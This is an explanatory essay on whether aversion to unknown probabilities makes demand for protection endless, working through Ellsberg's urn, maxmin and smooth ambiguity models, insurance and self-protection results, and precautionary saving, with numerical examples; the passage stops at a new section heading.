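# Does aversion to unknown risks create a demand for protection that never ends?

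## What it would mean for hedging never to stop

Ambiguity aversion is a preference for bets with known odds over comparable bets with unknown odds. Economists and philosophers have argued about it since 1961, when Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment with an urn of coloured balls. Under some of the decision rules that theorists have since proposed to model this preference, an agent plans for the worst case it takes seriously. Such an agent can cover every danger it knows and still imagine others, each of which may be a reason to buy more protection. Whether it would ever stop buying depends partly on what "stop" means.

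Whether hedging ever stops affects how very rich or powerful actors would behave. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on the long-run future, sets out the argument (and doubts about it) that people's private wants are quickly satisfied as their wealth grows, so even a weak desire to do good would eventually direct most of their resources. A desire for safety that was never satisfied would undercut that argument.

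### Expected utility and priors

Most formal work on this question starts from expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the agent. The agent values an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the products. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 8 in any weather, while leaving it at home is worth 10 on a dry day and 0 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it at home is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so the agent carries it. If the chance is 10%, leaving it at home is worth 9, so the agent leaves it.

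The agent needs probabilities for this, and a prior is the probabilities it assigns before new evidence arrives. Hansen and Sargent, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and Misspecification*, describe a prior as the decision maker's subjective belief about the unknown quantities in a statistical model. Suppose a bag of 100 balls holds either 70 black ones or 30, and the agent gives each possibility a prior of one half. It draws a black ball and puts it back. Its probability that the bag holds 70 black balls should rise to 0.7, and its probability of drawing black next should rise from 0.5 to 0.58.

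Each additional coin usually adds less utility than the one before. Suppose a person's utility is the square root of her wealth, and she has 10,000 coins and a 10% chance of losing 7,500 of them. Her expected utility is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 50 = 95, the same as if she had 9,025 coins for certain. She would therefore pay up to 975 coins to remove a risk with an average loss of 750. This is ordinary risk aversion, which occurs even when the probabilities are known.

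Bounded utility is a stronger assumption than diminishing marginal utility. The square root of wealth has diminishing marginal utility but no ceiling. For an example with a ceiling, let utility be w/(w + 1), with wealth w in millions. One million gives 0.5, nine million 0.9, ninety-nine million 0.99, and no fortune reaches 1. This function also has a floor of 0 at zero wealth. The logarithm, a common choice in economics, rises without limit as wealth grows and falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Ceilings and floors affect hedging differently. The owner of ninety-nine million has at most 0.01 left to gain but 0.99 to lose, so the ceiling reduces her interest in more money but not her fear of ruin. A floor limits how bad ruin can be, and therefore how much she would give up to avoid it.

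### Known and unknown probabilities

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty by where the probabilities come from. He used "risk" for odds that someone can calculate, as a gambler does with a fair die, or count, as an insurer does with past fires among similar houses. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can only estimate his odds, because too few cases resemble his. Knight called this "uncertainty", though he granted that real cases fall on a range between the two.

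Knight separated risk from uncertainty for a commercial reason. A firm that pools enough measurable risks turns its losses into a predictable cost, so a measurable uncertainty, he wrote, is "not in effect an uncertainty at all". Nobody can pool one-off judgements this way, so an agent facing true uncertainty cannot count on buying insurance at a calculable price and has to look for safety elsewhere.

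Economists now often use "Knightian uncertainty" as another name for ambiguity, the condition in which the probabilities are not known. Knight himself thought that people in this condition still use probabilities. In his example, a manufacturer forms an estimate and then judges how far to trust it. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, stress that Knight (1921) believed people faced with a single uncertain event act on their estimate as they would on any other probability. Such people are still expected-utility agents with a prior, whereas Ellsberg identified a pattern of choice that no prior can produce.

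His urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in an undisclosed mix. A person draws one ball and chooses between bets A and B, then between bets C and D.

| Bet | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $0 | $0 | 1/3 |
| B | $0 | $100 | $0 | between 0 and 2/3 |
| C | $100 | $0 | $100 | between 1/3 and 1 |
| D | $0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

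Machina and Siniscalchi report that people typically choose A over B and D over C, though how often and under what conditions is a question for the laboratory evidence. No prior can explain both choices. Each bet pays either $100 or nothing, so anyone with a prior, whatever her attitude to risk, picks the bet she thinks is likelier to win. Choosing A over B therefore means she thinks red is likelier than black, while choosing D over C means she thinks "black or yellow" is likelier than "red or yellow". Since yellow appears on both sides, the second choice implies that she thinks black is likelier than red, which contradicts the first.

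A person can escape the contradiction by admitting more than one prior. Suppose she treats every mix of black and yellow as possible and judges each bet by its worst case. The worst-case chances of winning are 1/3 for A, 0 for B, 1/3 for C and 2/3 for D, so she picks A and D, the common pattern. This rule, called maxmin expected utility, chooses the option with the highest expected utility under its worst prior in the set. It can make knowing the odds worth money. If she values money in proportion to its amount, she would pay up to $33 to exchange bet B for bet A. Someone who values money the same way but has a single prior, with a probability of one third for each colour, would pay nothing.

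*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes a milder attitude. In Ellsberg's account, many reasonable people do not expect the worst but act as if it were somewhat more likely than their best estimate suggests. A smaller set of priors has the same effect. If the agent considers only mixes in which black has a chance between 1/4 and 5/12, the worst case for B is 1/4 and for C 7/12, so she still prefers A and D but would pay only about $8 to exchange B for A. How much protection a worst-case rule calls for therefore depends heavily on which cases go into the set, and the rule does not specify them.

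The title of Ellsberg's paper refers to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms for consistent choice imply that an agent has a single prior. Savage knew that real beliefs are vaguer than that. Hansen and Sargent quote a 1957 letter in which he told Karl Popper he would gladly adopt a good mathematical model of vagueness but despaired of finding one.

A defender of the axioms can answer the urn example with a coin toss. The person bets on black if a fair coin lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Whatever the mix of black and yellow, her chance of winning is exactly 1/3, the same as for a bet on red, and the hedge costs her nothing. This answer works if she judges the whole plan before the toss. If she judges her bet after the coin lands, she again faces a bet on one colour at unknown odds.

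Hansen and Sargent add a further layer, misspecification, in which the model may give wrong predictions in ways its user has not listed. In Ellsberg's urn, this would be the possibility that some of the balls are green. Misspecification matters for endless hedging because a set of priors over black and yellow has limits, but it is much less obvious where a list of possible mistakes ends.

### Four ways of buying safety

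"Hedging" here covers insurance, self-insurance, self-protection and saving. Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker drew the standard distinctions among the first three in 1972. With insurance, a household pays a premium and somebody else bears the cost of a loss such as a kitchen fire, but the fire is just as likely and as severe. Self-insurance makes the household's own loss smaller if it happens. *Prevention and precaution*, by Courbage, Rey and Treich, gives sprinklers and seat belts as examples. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as a stronger lock does. Many measures do both: good brakes prevent some collisions and make others less severe. Saving, such as keeping six months' wages in a bank account, changes neither the likelihood nor the size of a loss, but it leaves the household better able to bear any loss, including one it never thought of.

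Fear does not raise all four equally. In the results Courbage and colleagues survey, where probabilities are known, a more risk-averse person always buys more self-insurance, because it moves wealth from good outcomes to bad ones, but she does not always buy more self-protection. If she fits an expensive lock and a burglar gets in anyway, she has lost the price of the lock as well, so the lock makes her worst outcome worse. With quadratic utility, for example, more risk aversion raises spending on self-protection only if the initial probability of loss is below one half. Hofmann and Peter (2016), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, let the agent save as well and still found that more risk aversion always raises self-insurance but raises self-protection only if the loss is improbable enough.

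In *Prevention and Precaution*, the current edition of the survey, Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025) use "precaution" for action against a possible harm while information is poor and may improve. This adds the option of waiting to learn. *National self-insurance and self-protection against adversity* extends the categories to countries, including those that can find no insurer. A state's grain reserve would count as self-insurance, and a treaty that makes war less likely would count as self-protection.

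### Three tests for "never stops"

People who worry that hedging has no end may have any of three claims in mind.

1. **The marginal test.** The last unit of protection still has some value: one more lock would still make theft a little less likely.
2. **The total test.** Spending on protection rises without limit as resources grow.
3. **The share test.** Spending on protection keeps a fixed or rising share of resources, however large they grow.

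Only protection that passes the share test counts as open-ended hedging.

The marginal test is very easy to pass, and passing it does not show that hedging never stops. In the models that Courbage and colleagues survey, every further unit of self-protection lowers the probability of loss, by less and less, but the agent still stops at a finite amount, where the next unit would cost more than it is worth. For example, if a merchant spends x coins on guards, the chance that thieves take his goods might be 1/(1 + x). With goods worth 100 coins, he spends 9 to minimize the sum of his expected loss and his guards' wages, which brings the chance of theft down to 10%. Every further coin would still lower that chance, but a tenth would cut his expected loss by only 0.91 coins, so he stops at nine.

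As he grows richer, his demand for protection depends on where he keeps his wealth. He might own one house with goods worth 100 coins and hold the rest in land that nobody can steal, or he might put everything in a single vault. Or he might build more and more separate stores, each holding goods worth 100 coins and needing its own guards.

| Fortune (coins) | One house | One vault | Separate stores |
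|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 (9%) | 9 (9%) | 9 (9%) |
| 10,000 | 9 (0.09%) | 99 (1%) | 900 (9%) |
| 1,000,000 | 9 (0.0009%) | 999 (0.1%) | 90,000 (9%) |

The house passes the marginal test but fails the total test. The vault passes the total test because spending on it grows without limit, roughly as the square root of the fortune. But that spending shrinks towards zero as a share of the fortune, and only the stores pass the share test.

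An agent can pass this test and still have a great deal left over. The owner of the stores has 91% of his fortune for other purposes, whatever its size, and an agent that spent 1% on safety forever would also be an open-ended hedger. The argument about generosity therefore depends on how large the share is as well as whether it persists, and a share that is large or keeps rising would damage the argument.

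The merchant also knows his odds exactly, so hedging that never stops can come from known risks alone. Evidence that someone spends a steady share on safety therefore does not show that unknown probabilities are the cause.

To see what ambiguity might add, suppose the merchant keeps everything in the vault and doesn't know how skilled the thieves are. The chance of theft is k/(k + x), where x is his spending on protection and k, the thieves' skill, could be anywhere from 1 to 4. If he plans for the worst case, he assumes k is 4. With a fortune of 10,000 coins he then spends 196, compared with 99 if he were certain that k was 1. With a million he spends 1,996, compared with 999. Planning for the worst roughly doubles his spending, but the share of his fortune that he spends still falls towards zero as he gets richer. Now suppose the highest k he considers possible is always one hundredth of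 his fortune. He then spends about 9% of his fortune at every level of wealth, with or without the vault. In this example, a fixed worst case raises the cost of safety without making it open-ended, but a worst case that grows in proportion to his fortune does make it open-ended.

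## Theory: buying protection once when the probabilities are unknown

The simplest purchase of protection is one insurance policy against one loss. Suppose a woman has $100 and would lose $50 of it in a fire. An insurer charges 5 cents per dollar of coverage, so a policy that pays her $50 after a fire costs $2.50. She has little data about fires and thinks the chance of one is between 1% and 10%. Her utility is the logarithm of her wealth.

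If she settles on a single prior of 2%, she buys nothing. Her first dollar of cover would cost 5 cents. After a fire, when an extra dollar adds about 1/50 to her utility, it would leave her 95 cents better off. Without a fire, when a dollar adds about 1/100, she would be 5 cents worse off. Her expected gain in utility is 0.02 × 0.95/50 = 0.00038, which is less than her expected loss of 0.98 × 0.05/100 = 0.00049. She is still risk-averse, but the fair price at a 2% chance of fire is 2 cents, and a risk-averse person may refuse cover that costs more than the fair price (Côté, Wang and Wu, 2025, *Risk-insurance parity*). She would start to buy at a prior of about 2.6%, and at 5% she would insure the whole loss.

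### Planning for the worst prior

She may instead decline to settle on one number and plan for the worst, like the person who picks bets A and D from Ellsberg's urn. Written out, maxmin expected utility gives an option f the value

V(f) = min over P in C of Σ P(s) · u(f(s))

Here s is a state of the world, such as "fire" or "no fire", f(s) is what she ends up with in that state, u is her utility function and C is her set of priors. She chooses the option with the highest V.

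Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, proved which preferences fit this formula. Economists usually cite the 1989 journal version. Four of their conditions are routine: the agent can rank all options consistently, her ranking has no sudden jumps, she likes an option at least as much as another if it is at least as good in every state, and she is not indifferent between everything. The other two depart from expected utility.

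Expected utility requires independence, which means that if she prefers f to g, she must also prefer a coin toss between f and h to a coin toss between g and h, whatever h is. Ellsberg's urn shows why someone who dislikes unknown odds would violate this. She is indifferent between a bet on black and a bet on yellow, so independence requires her to stay indifferent when each is mixed half and half with the yellow bet. But the first mixture is the coin-toss hedge, with its known chance of 1/3, while the second is just the yellow bet, whose chance could be zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the standard axiom ignores hedging. They keep independence only where h is a constant, an option that yields the same thing in every state and so cannot offset anything. They add uncertainty aversion, which means that if she is indifferent between f and g, she likes a mixture of them at least as much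 as either.

Anyone who meets these conditions behaves as if she had a utility function and a unique set of priors, and ranked each option by its expected utility under the prior in the set that is worst for it. Conversely, anyone who behaves this way meets the conditions. Because the set is unique, an observer who saw enough of her choices could work it out. But the conditions don't restrict how wide the set is. It can range from a single prior, which makes her an ordinary expected-utility agent, to every possible prior. Modellers therefore have to fix the set some other way. For example, in *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, Melo (2026) includes every prior within a chosen distance of a benchmark. A related approach admits all priors but penalizes them by their distance from the benchmark.

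### Where the worst-case buyer stops

The table gives the woman's position at four levels of cover. The last four columns show the certain sum she would find as good as that position, first under each of three single priors and then under the worst prior between 1% and 10%.

| Cover | Wealth if no fire | Wealth after a fire | 1% prior | 2% prior | 10% prior | Worst prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
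| $0 | $100.00 | $50.00 | $99.31 | $98.62 | $93.30 | $93.30 |
| $25 | $98.75 | $73.75 | $98.46 | $98.18 | $95.91 | $95.91 |
| $50 | $97.50 | $97.50 | $97.50 | $97.50 | $97.50 | $97.50 |
| $75 | $96.25 | $121.25 | $96.47 | $96.70 | $98.50 | $96.47 |

With less than $50 of cover, a fire leaves her poorer, so the worst prior is a 10% chance of fire. As she approaches full cover, another dollar of it is worth about 10 cents to her and costs 5 cents. With more than $50 of cover, a fire would leave her richer, so the worst prior switches to 1% and another dollar of cover is worth about 1 cent. She therefore buys exactly $50 of cover.

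She would buy exactly $50 of cover at any price between 1 and 10 cents. The logarithm doesn't affect this, because at full cover she has the same wealth in both states and her marginal utility cancels out of the comparison. Outside that range the logarithm does affect how much she buys. At 12 cents she buys about $32 of cover, and above roughly 18 cents she buys none. Below 1 cent she would buy more than $50 if the insurer allowed it.

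*Objective and Subjective Rationality*, a paper on the foundations of the maxmin rule, offers two standards for judging whether a choice like buying the $50 of cover is reasonable. A choice is "objectively rational" if it does at least as well as the alternative under every prior in the set, and "subjectively rational" if its worst case is at least as good as the alternative's. Full cover costs her the equivalent of $1.81 if the true chance is 1% and gains her $4.20 if it is 10%, so only the subjective standard lets her rank full cover against none.

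The range of prices at which she does not trade also appears in the theory of investment. In *Uncertainty Aversion, Risk Aversion, and the Optimal Choice of Portfolio*, Dow and Werlang (1992) considered an agent who divides her wealth between a safe asset and an uncertain one. They found a range of prices at which she neither buys the uncertain asset nor sells it short (bets against it), whereas expected utility predicts exactly one such price. Their agent's probabilities need not add up to one. In the fire example, she would give a fire a weight of 1% and no fire a weight of 90%, leaving 9% unassigned. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that their theory coincides with this one for weights like these.

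Someone who owns no house illustrates the inertia. If she plans for the worst, she will pay at most 1 cent for a ticket that pays $1 if there is a fire, and she will want at least 10 cents to issue one. At any price in between, she does nothing. A homeowner with full cover is in the same position, since she has no stake in whether the fire happens. Any further cover would be a gamble at unknown odds, so the aversion that led her to buy $50 of cover also keeps her from buying more.

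Plain pessimism would lead her to buy more than full cover. If she were sure that the chance of loss was 10%, she would see cover at 5 cents per dollar as a bargain and, if the insurer allowed it, would buy about $153 of it, three times what she could lose. Insurers generally don't allow this, and the models of insurance demand discussed below assume that no payment exceeds the loss, a rule that insurers call the indemnity principle. Under the worst-case rule, she would choose to stop at full cover even without that limit, as long as the price stays in the range.

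Cover for a named loss is therefore capped at the size of the loss. Widening her set of priors raises the price she will pay but not the cap. Even if she let the chance of fire be anything from 0 to 100%, she would still buy $50 of cover, now at any price up to $1 per dollar of cover. A woman with a single prior of 4% buys about $29 of cover when she has $100 and none once her wealth passes $240, because she can then bear the loss herself. The worst-case buyer never stops buying $50 of cover, however rich she becomes, but it costs her only $2.50 each time, which is 2.5% of her wealth when she has $100 and 0.025% when she has $10,000. As with the merchant's separate stores, her spending would keep pace with her wealth only if the possible loss grew with it.

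### Weighing all the priors

The worst-case buyer gives the 10% prior all the weight, however far-fetched she finds it. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, proposed a milder rule, which they published in 2005:

V(f) = Σ μ(P) · φ( Σ P(s) · u(f(s)) )

The inner sum is expected utility under one prior. The weight μ(P) is the agent's probability that this prior is the right one, and φ is an increasing function that she applies to each expected utility before averaging. If φ is linear, she maximises expected utility under the average prior. If φ is concave, priors under which she does badly count for more, just as a concave u makes poor outcomes count for more. The more concave φ is, the more averse she is to ambiguity, and maxmin is the extreme case in which that aversion is infinite.

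Klibanoff and colleagues describe a manager who asks several experts for the probability that a venture will succeed and gets different answers. She thinks there is a 20% chance that a particular expert is the best informed. Because this is only her own guess, she may want to act on it more cautiously than on a 20% chance of winning a lottery whose rules she has read. They assume that she maximizes expected utility both when she bets on known lotteries and when she bets on which expert's probability is right, but that her utility function is more risk-averse in the second case.

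This construction separates what she believes, described by μ, from how she feels about it, described by φ. The maxmin set combines the two. If one buyer has a wider set than another, she may know less or be more fearful, and we can't tell which from her purchases alone. The economist Larry Epstein criticized the smooth model in 2010 with thought experiments in Ellsberg's style. Its creators replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that these cases are not paradoxes for it and that it still separates beliefs from attitudes.

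Suppose the woman in the fire example gives a probability of 8/9 to the 1% prior and 1/9 to the 10% prior. Her average is 2%, the probability at which she bought nothing. Klibanoff and colleagues derive φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α as the form of φ under which ambiguity aversion is constant, with α as its strength. With this φ and her logarithmic utility, she still buys nothing until α reaches about 8. She buys about $11 of cover when α is 20, about $35 when it is 100 and about $48 when it is 1,000. Her cover approaches $50 but never reaches it. At full cover every prior gives her the same expected utility, so the curvature of φ has no effect and she values the last dollar of cover at 2 cents when it costs 5. Her demand has no flat stretch at full cover, unlike the worst-case buyer's, because that inertia comes from the kink in the maxmin rule and the smooth model has no kink.

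A third family of rules puts a weight κ on the worst prior and the remaining weight on the best one. With less than full cover, the woman acts as if the chance of fire were 1% plus κ times 9 percentage points. If κ is 1/9, this comes to 2%, and she buys no cover. If κ is 0.6, it is 6.4%, but beyond full cover, where the worst and best priors swap, it is 4.6%. She therefore holds exactly $50 of cover at prices between 4.6 and 6.4 cents. As κ falls to one half, this range shrinks to a single price, 5.5 cents, and the inertia disappears.

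### Policies for losses of many sizes

Real fires cause losses of many sizes, not just $50 or nothing. Kenneth Arrow showed in the 1960s that when losses vary in size and the insurer charges more than the fair price, the best policy under expected utility has a straight deductible. The buyer bears losses up to a fixed amount and the insurer pays everything above it. In *Optimal insurance design of ambiguous risks*, Gollier (2013) derived the best policy for a buyer who follows the smooth model.

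In one of his numerical examples, the buyer has 11 units of wealth and may lose anything from 0 to 10. She considers two loss distributions equally likely, one in which small losses are the most common and its mirror image, in which large losses are. The insurer charges 11% above the fair price. Without ambiguity aversion, she chooses a deductible of 5.03, so she receives 4.97 for a loss of 10. With ambiguity aversion, she receives 7.22 for the same loss. Her payout then rises by 1.25 for every extra unit of loss, because the bad distribution makes large losses more likely.

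Ambiguity aversion can also lead people to buy less insurance. Suppose a driver knows quite well how often cars like hers are wrecked but has little idea how often hers will get scratched, and scratches cost less than her deductible. A slightly lower deductible would help her only after a serious accident, a risk she already knows quite well. It would also raise her premium, which she has to pay even if scratches turn out to be frequent and leave her short of money. Ambiguity aversion makes her give more weight to that scenario, so she chooses a higher deductible. Gollier proves this for buyers who are mildly averse to ambiguity and whose scenarios can be ranked from better to worse. If her ambiguity concerned only losses above the deductible, it would not change her policy, because the insurer already pays every additional dollar of those losses.

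Birghila, Boonen and Ghossoub (2020), in *Optimal Insurance under Maxmin Expected Utility*, solved for the best policy when the buyer follows the worst-case rule and the insurer has a single prior. If the insurer thinks an event is impossible and the buyer does not, the best policy covers that event in full. The insurer expects never to pay, so he believes the extra cover costs him nothing, and the buyer values it. A buyer might therefore get cover against many such events, though never for more than the loss from each. In their numerical work, a larger set of priors left the buyer worse off by her own assessment and raised her willingness to pay for insurance.

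Some of the policies in this literature would reward buyers for making the damage worse. In Gollier's example, the payment rises by 1.25 for each unit of damage. Birghila and colleagues therefore solve their problem again under a "no-sabotage" condition, which requires both the payment and the buyer's uncovered loss to rise with the damage.

Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Insurance under Bregman-Wasserstein Divergence*, model a buyer who has a benchmark estimate of her losses and considers every distribution within a certain distance of it. The distance may count an underestimate of her losses more heavily than an overestimate, or the reverse. She judges a policy by a high quantile of her loss, such as the amount her loss would exceed only one year in a hundred, and mixes the worst and best cases as with κ above. If she puts most of the weight on the worst case,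 counting underestimates more heavily lowers her demand for insurance, because fewer of the very bad distributions stay within the distance. Widening the distance raises her demand until her worst case is the largest possible loss, after which further widening has no effect.

That ceiling depends on an assumption. Jiang and colleagues, like Birghila and colleagues, assume that there is a largest possible loss and that the buyer knows what it is. This is easier to accept for a house than for a danger that nobody has yet identified.

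### Making the loss less likely

Ambiguity aversion, like risk aversion, affects self-protection differently from insurance and self-insurance. Alary, Gollier and Treich (2012) used the smooth model to compare them in *The Effect of Ambiguity Aversion on Insurance and Self-protection*, assuming that only the probability of one state, such as a fire, is ambiguous.

Their starting point is that an ambiguity-averse agent acts like an expected-utility agent with a gloomier prior. If U(P) is her expected utility under prior P, she behaves as if the chance of fire were

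p̂ = Σ μ(P) · φ′(U(P)) · p(P) ÷ Σ μ(P) · φ′(U(P))

where p(P) is the chance of fire under P. Because φ′ is larger where U is lower, this exceeds her average estimate whenever a fire would hurt her. A higher p̂ makes a dollar after the fire more valuable, so she buys more insurance and more self-insurance, such as sprinklers. With one possible loss this always holds.

Now suppose that a safety inspection would lower the chance of fire by one percentage point, whatever that chance is. The benefit is one hundredth of the difference in utility between having a fire and not having one. That difference is the same whether fires are common or rare, so a more pessimistic prior does not raise the benefit. But she must also pay the fee when the fire happens anyway and she has only $50 left, and losing money hurts more then. A more pessimistic prior makes that outcome more likely, so the fee hurts more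 on average and she is willing to pay less for the inspection.

Alary and colleagues prove this for agents who become less averse to a given gamble as they grow richer, such as those with logarithmic utility, and for losses that are severe relative to the agent's other possible outcomes. The effect reverses for milder losses within a fairly narrow band. The reduction is larger if the protective measure makes the odds more ambiguous by working well where the danger is small and badly where it is large.

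Arthur Snow had reported the opposite in 2011, finding that ambiguity aversion always raises self-protection in his model. Alary and colleagues explain that the two results do not conflict, because Snow assumed that a measure removes the same proportion of the risk under every prior. The measure therefore reduces the risk by more percentage points where the danger is greater. An ambiguity-averse agent gives more weight to the bad priors, which are also the ones under which the measure does the most good.

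The table compares two versions of the woman with $100 when she has no insurance. One version uses her average prior of 2%, which comes from giving a probability of 8/9 to the 1% prior and 1/9 to the 10% prior. The other version plans for the worst prior.

| Effect of the measure | If the chance is 1% | If the chance is 10% | Worth to her at the average prior | Worth to her at the worst prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
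| Takes off one percentage point | falls to 0% | falls to 9% | $0.68 | $0.63 |
| Takes off a tenth of the risk | falls to 0.9% | falls to 9% | $0.14 | $0.63 |
| Works only where the danger is small | falls to 0.5% | stays at 10% | $0.30 | $0 |

Which row applies depends on the protective measure, so a general theory of preferences cannot settle it. A fire door may well remove a fixed proportion of the risk. A lock that stops amateurs but not professionals belongs in the last row, and an owner who plans for professional burglars will not buy it at any price. People usually design precautions against mechanisms they understand, so the last row may be the common case for poorly understood dangers. An agent who plans for the worst would then spend little on prevention and put her money into insurance or savings.

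Alary and colleagues show that ambiguity aversion always raises what an agent will pay to remove a risk altogether, because doing so also removes the ambiguity. The woman at the average prior would pay $1.38 to make the fire impossible, and the worst-case woman would pay $6.70. No measure against this fire could be worth more to her than that. If she can insure at 5 cents, she will pay only $2.50 to remove the risk, because full cover gives her the same certainty at that price.

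All these results assume that she pays for the measure out of the same wealth that the fire may destroy. In 2011, Loïc Berger examined self-protection with two periods instead. If she pays this year, from $100 that is safe this year, to reduce the danger of a fire next year, she no longer pays the fee when she has just lost her house. The first measure in the table is then worth $0.69 to her under either approach, so planning for the worst no longer makes her spend less on it. The measure that cuts the risk by a tenth is still worth far more to the worst-case planner, and the lock that stops only amateurs is still worth nothing to her.

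## Theory: saving against an uncertain future

People stop buying insurance, at the latest, once it covers the whole loss. Saving is not tied to any one loss, so it has no such limit. If the demand for protection is ever endless, saving is a likely place to find it.

### Saving when the odds are known

Suppose a woman with logarithmic utility has $100 this year. She earns no interest and cares about next year as much as this one. If she is certain to earn $100 next year, she saves nothing. If she is equally likely to earn $50 or $150, she saves about $11, although her average income is the same. Economists call this $11 precautionary saving.

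The amount follows from a first-order condition, which holds when she cannot gain by moving another dollar from one year to the other:

u′(c₀) = βR · E[u′(c₁)]

Here c₀ and c₁ are her spending this year and next, u′ is marginal utility (the utility that one more dollar adds), and E is the average over possible outcomes. The discount factor β is the weight she gives to next year's utility, and R is what a saved dollar grows to. Both are 1 in this example. If she saved nothing, one more dollar would add 1/100 = 0.0100 to her utility this year, but next year it would add the average of 1/50 and 1/150, which is 0.0133, so she saves. She stops at about $11.24, where both sides equal 0.0113.

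She saves because a bad year raises her marginal utility by more than a good year lowers it. With quadratic utility, marginal utility is a straight line and the two changes cancel, so she would still dislike risk but would do no precautionary saving of this kind. According to QuantEcon's online lecture *Robust Consumption Smoothing and Precautionary Savings*, the ordinary precautionary motive requires marginal utility to be convex.

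The motive weakens quickly with wealth. If the same woman had $10,000 this year and faced the same uncertain income, the uncertainty would add only about 25 cents to her saving. If her uncertain income also grew a hundredfold, she would save about $1,124, the same 11% as before.

To apply the three tests to a saver, it helps to count as protection only the extra amount she saves because of uncertainty, compared with an equally rich person with a certain income. By that measure, the woman with $10,000 and an ordinary income passes the marginal test and fails the other two.

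### Patient savers

A two-year model is too short to show someone building a fortune. Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, studied a consumer who lives forever, receives an uncertain income and can borrow only up to a limit. The outcome depends mainly on βR, which compares the reward for waiting with the consumer's impatience. At 4% interest, βR equals 1 if she values next year's utility at about 96% of this year's.

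If βR is above 1, her consumption eventually grows without bound, whether or not her income is certain, as long as she earns something at some point. If βR is exactly 1 and her income is certain, her consumption never falls and generally settles at a finite level, the highest that her income can sustain. If βR is 1 and her income is uncertain enough that the present value of her future income always has some minimum spread, however much she has learned, her consumption grows without bound with probability one. If interest rates vary, the comparison with 1 uses their long-run average.

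The proof tracks how much the saver values one more coin of wealth. When βR is 1, she never expects this value to rise, and a convergence theorem implies that it must settle down in the long run. Suppose it settled at a positive number. Her consumption would then settle at a finite level while her income stayed unpredictable, so with some probability she would either break her borrowing limit or build up an ever larger fortune. She cannot break the limit, and spending a fixed amount out of an ever larger fortune cannot be optimal. The value of another coin must therefore fall to zero, which means that her consumption grows without bound.

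Chamberlain and Wilson assume that utility always rises with consumption but stays between zero and a maximum, so a ceiling on utility is not enough to make a patient saver stop. If utility is c/(c + 1), no fortune could raise the utility of someone who spends 1,000 coins a year by more than 0.001 in any year. They still have reason to save, because the first-order condition compares the value of a coin now with its value later, and both shrink together. The result does not depend on the bound, since Sotomayor found something similar in 1984 for unbounded utility when each year's income is independent of the last. The theorem does not cover a person who wants nothing beyond some finite level of consumption.

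The growth can be extremely slow. Suppose a woman with this utility function earns either 50 or 150 coins each year, with equal chances. The interest rate is 4% and βR equals 1. With a guaranteed income of 100, she would spend 100 a year forever. With the uncertain income, her spending will eventually pass a million coins a year. But once she has some savings, a 150-coin year lets her permanently raise her spending by only about 2 coins a year. By a rough calculation, her spending would take about 2,000 years to double from 100 and about 67,000 years to grow tenfold.

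Her fortune passes the total test, since it grows past any limit and she would never have built it if her income had been certain. Her yearly effort does not pass that test. The uncertainty makes her save about 1.4 extra coins a year when she spends 100, but only about 0.14 when she spends 1,000. This extra saving falls towards zero as a share of her resources, so she fails the share test.

Chamberlain and Wilson warn against explaining the result by saying that risk-averse people save more when the future is uncertain. They describe a consumer with quadratic utility and a finite life who spends his income every year, however uncertain it is, so his expected consumption never rises. Any explanation they could find for the infinite case ultimately relied on the convergence theorem. Applying the result to real people or institutions therefore requires assuming an unlimited horizon and patience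 that matches or exceeds the reward for waiting.

### Impatient savers

Carroll (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving*, analysed a saver who eventually stops building up savings relative to her income. In his baseline example, her income grows by 3% a year on average, subject to permanent and temporary shocks, and each year there is a 0.5% chance that she earns nothing. The interest rate is 4%, her discount factor β is 0.96, and her utility from consumption c is −1/c, which falls without limit as consumption approaches zero. She therefore never spends all her money, because she might earn nothing the next year.

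If her income were certain, she would want to keep her spending almost level from year to year while her income grows by 3%. She would like to spend some of her future income now, and only fear of a bad year holds her back. Carroll calls this growth impatience. He proves that when it is strong enough, and some weaker conditions hold, there is a single target ratio of resources to normal income. She expects her ratio to rise when it is below the target and to fall when it is above. In his example the target is less than two years' income, counting the current year's.

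When she has very little money, she spends about 93% of anything extra she receives. When she has a great deal, she spends about 4%, which is slightly more than the interest, so a large fortune slowly shrinks. At that level she behaves almost as if her income were certain. Carroll uses this to explain why greater uncertainty mainly affects people in the middle: the poor have no room to cut their spending, and the rich have little at risk.

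If she inherits a fortune, her precautionary saving dwindles and she fails the total and share tests. If her income grows instead, the shocks to it grow too, so her buffer grows in proportion and she passes the share test for the same reason as the merchant with separate stores.

In these two models, the saver with bounded utility accumulates forever and the one whose utility has no floor has a target, although one might expect bounded utility to favour stopping. The difference comes from the savers' patience. Patience does not separate the cases perfectly, since Chamberlain and Wilson cite an example in which consumption grows without bound even though βR is below 1.

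A saver can also pass the share test because she likes being rich. In standard models, consumption becomes a constant share of wealth as wealth grows. Ma and Toda (2025), in *Optimal Savings with Preference for Wealth*, added utility from wealth itself. They proved that if this utility flattens more slowly than utility from consumption, the share of wealth that people consume falls to zero. Suppose, in the two-period version of their model, that the utility of consuming c is −1/c, the utility of wealth is its logarithm, and there is no interest or discounting. Someone with 100 coins then consumes about 9.5% of them in the first period, while someone with 10,000 consumes 1% and someone with a million consumes 0.1%. The same formula would also describe a person who valued a reserve for the feeling of security it gave. But the example contains no uncertainty, so the endless saving comes entirely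 from the assumed taste for wealth.

### Distrusting the forecast

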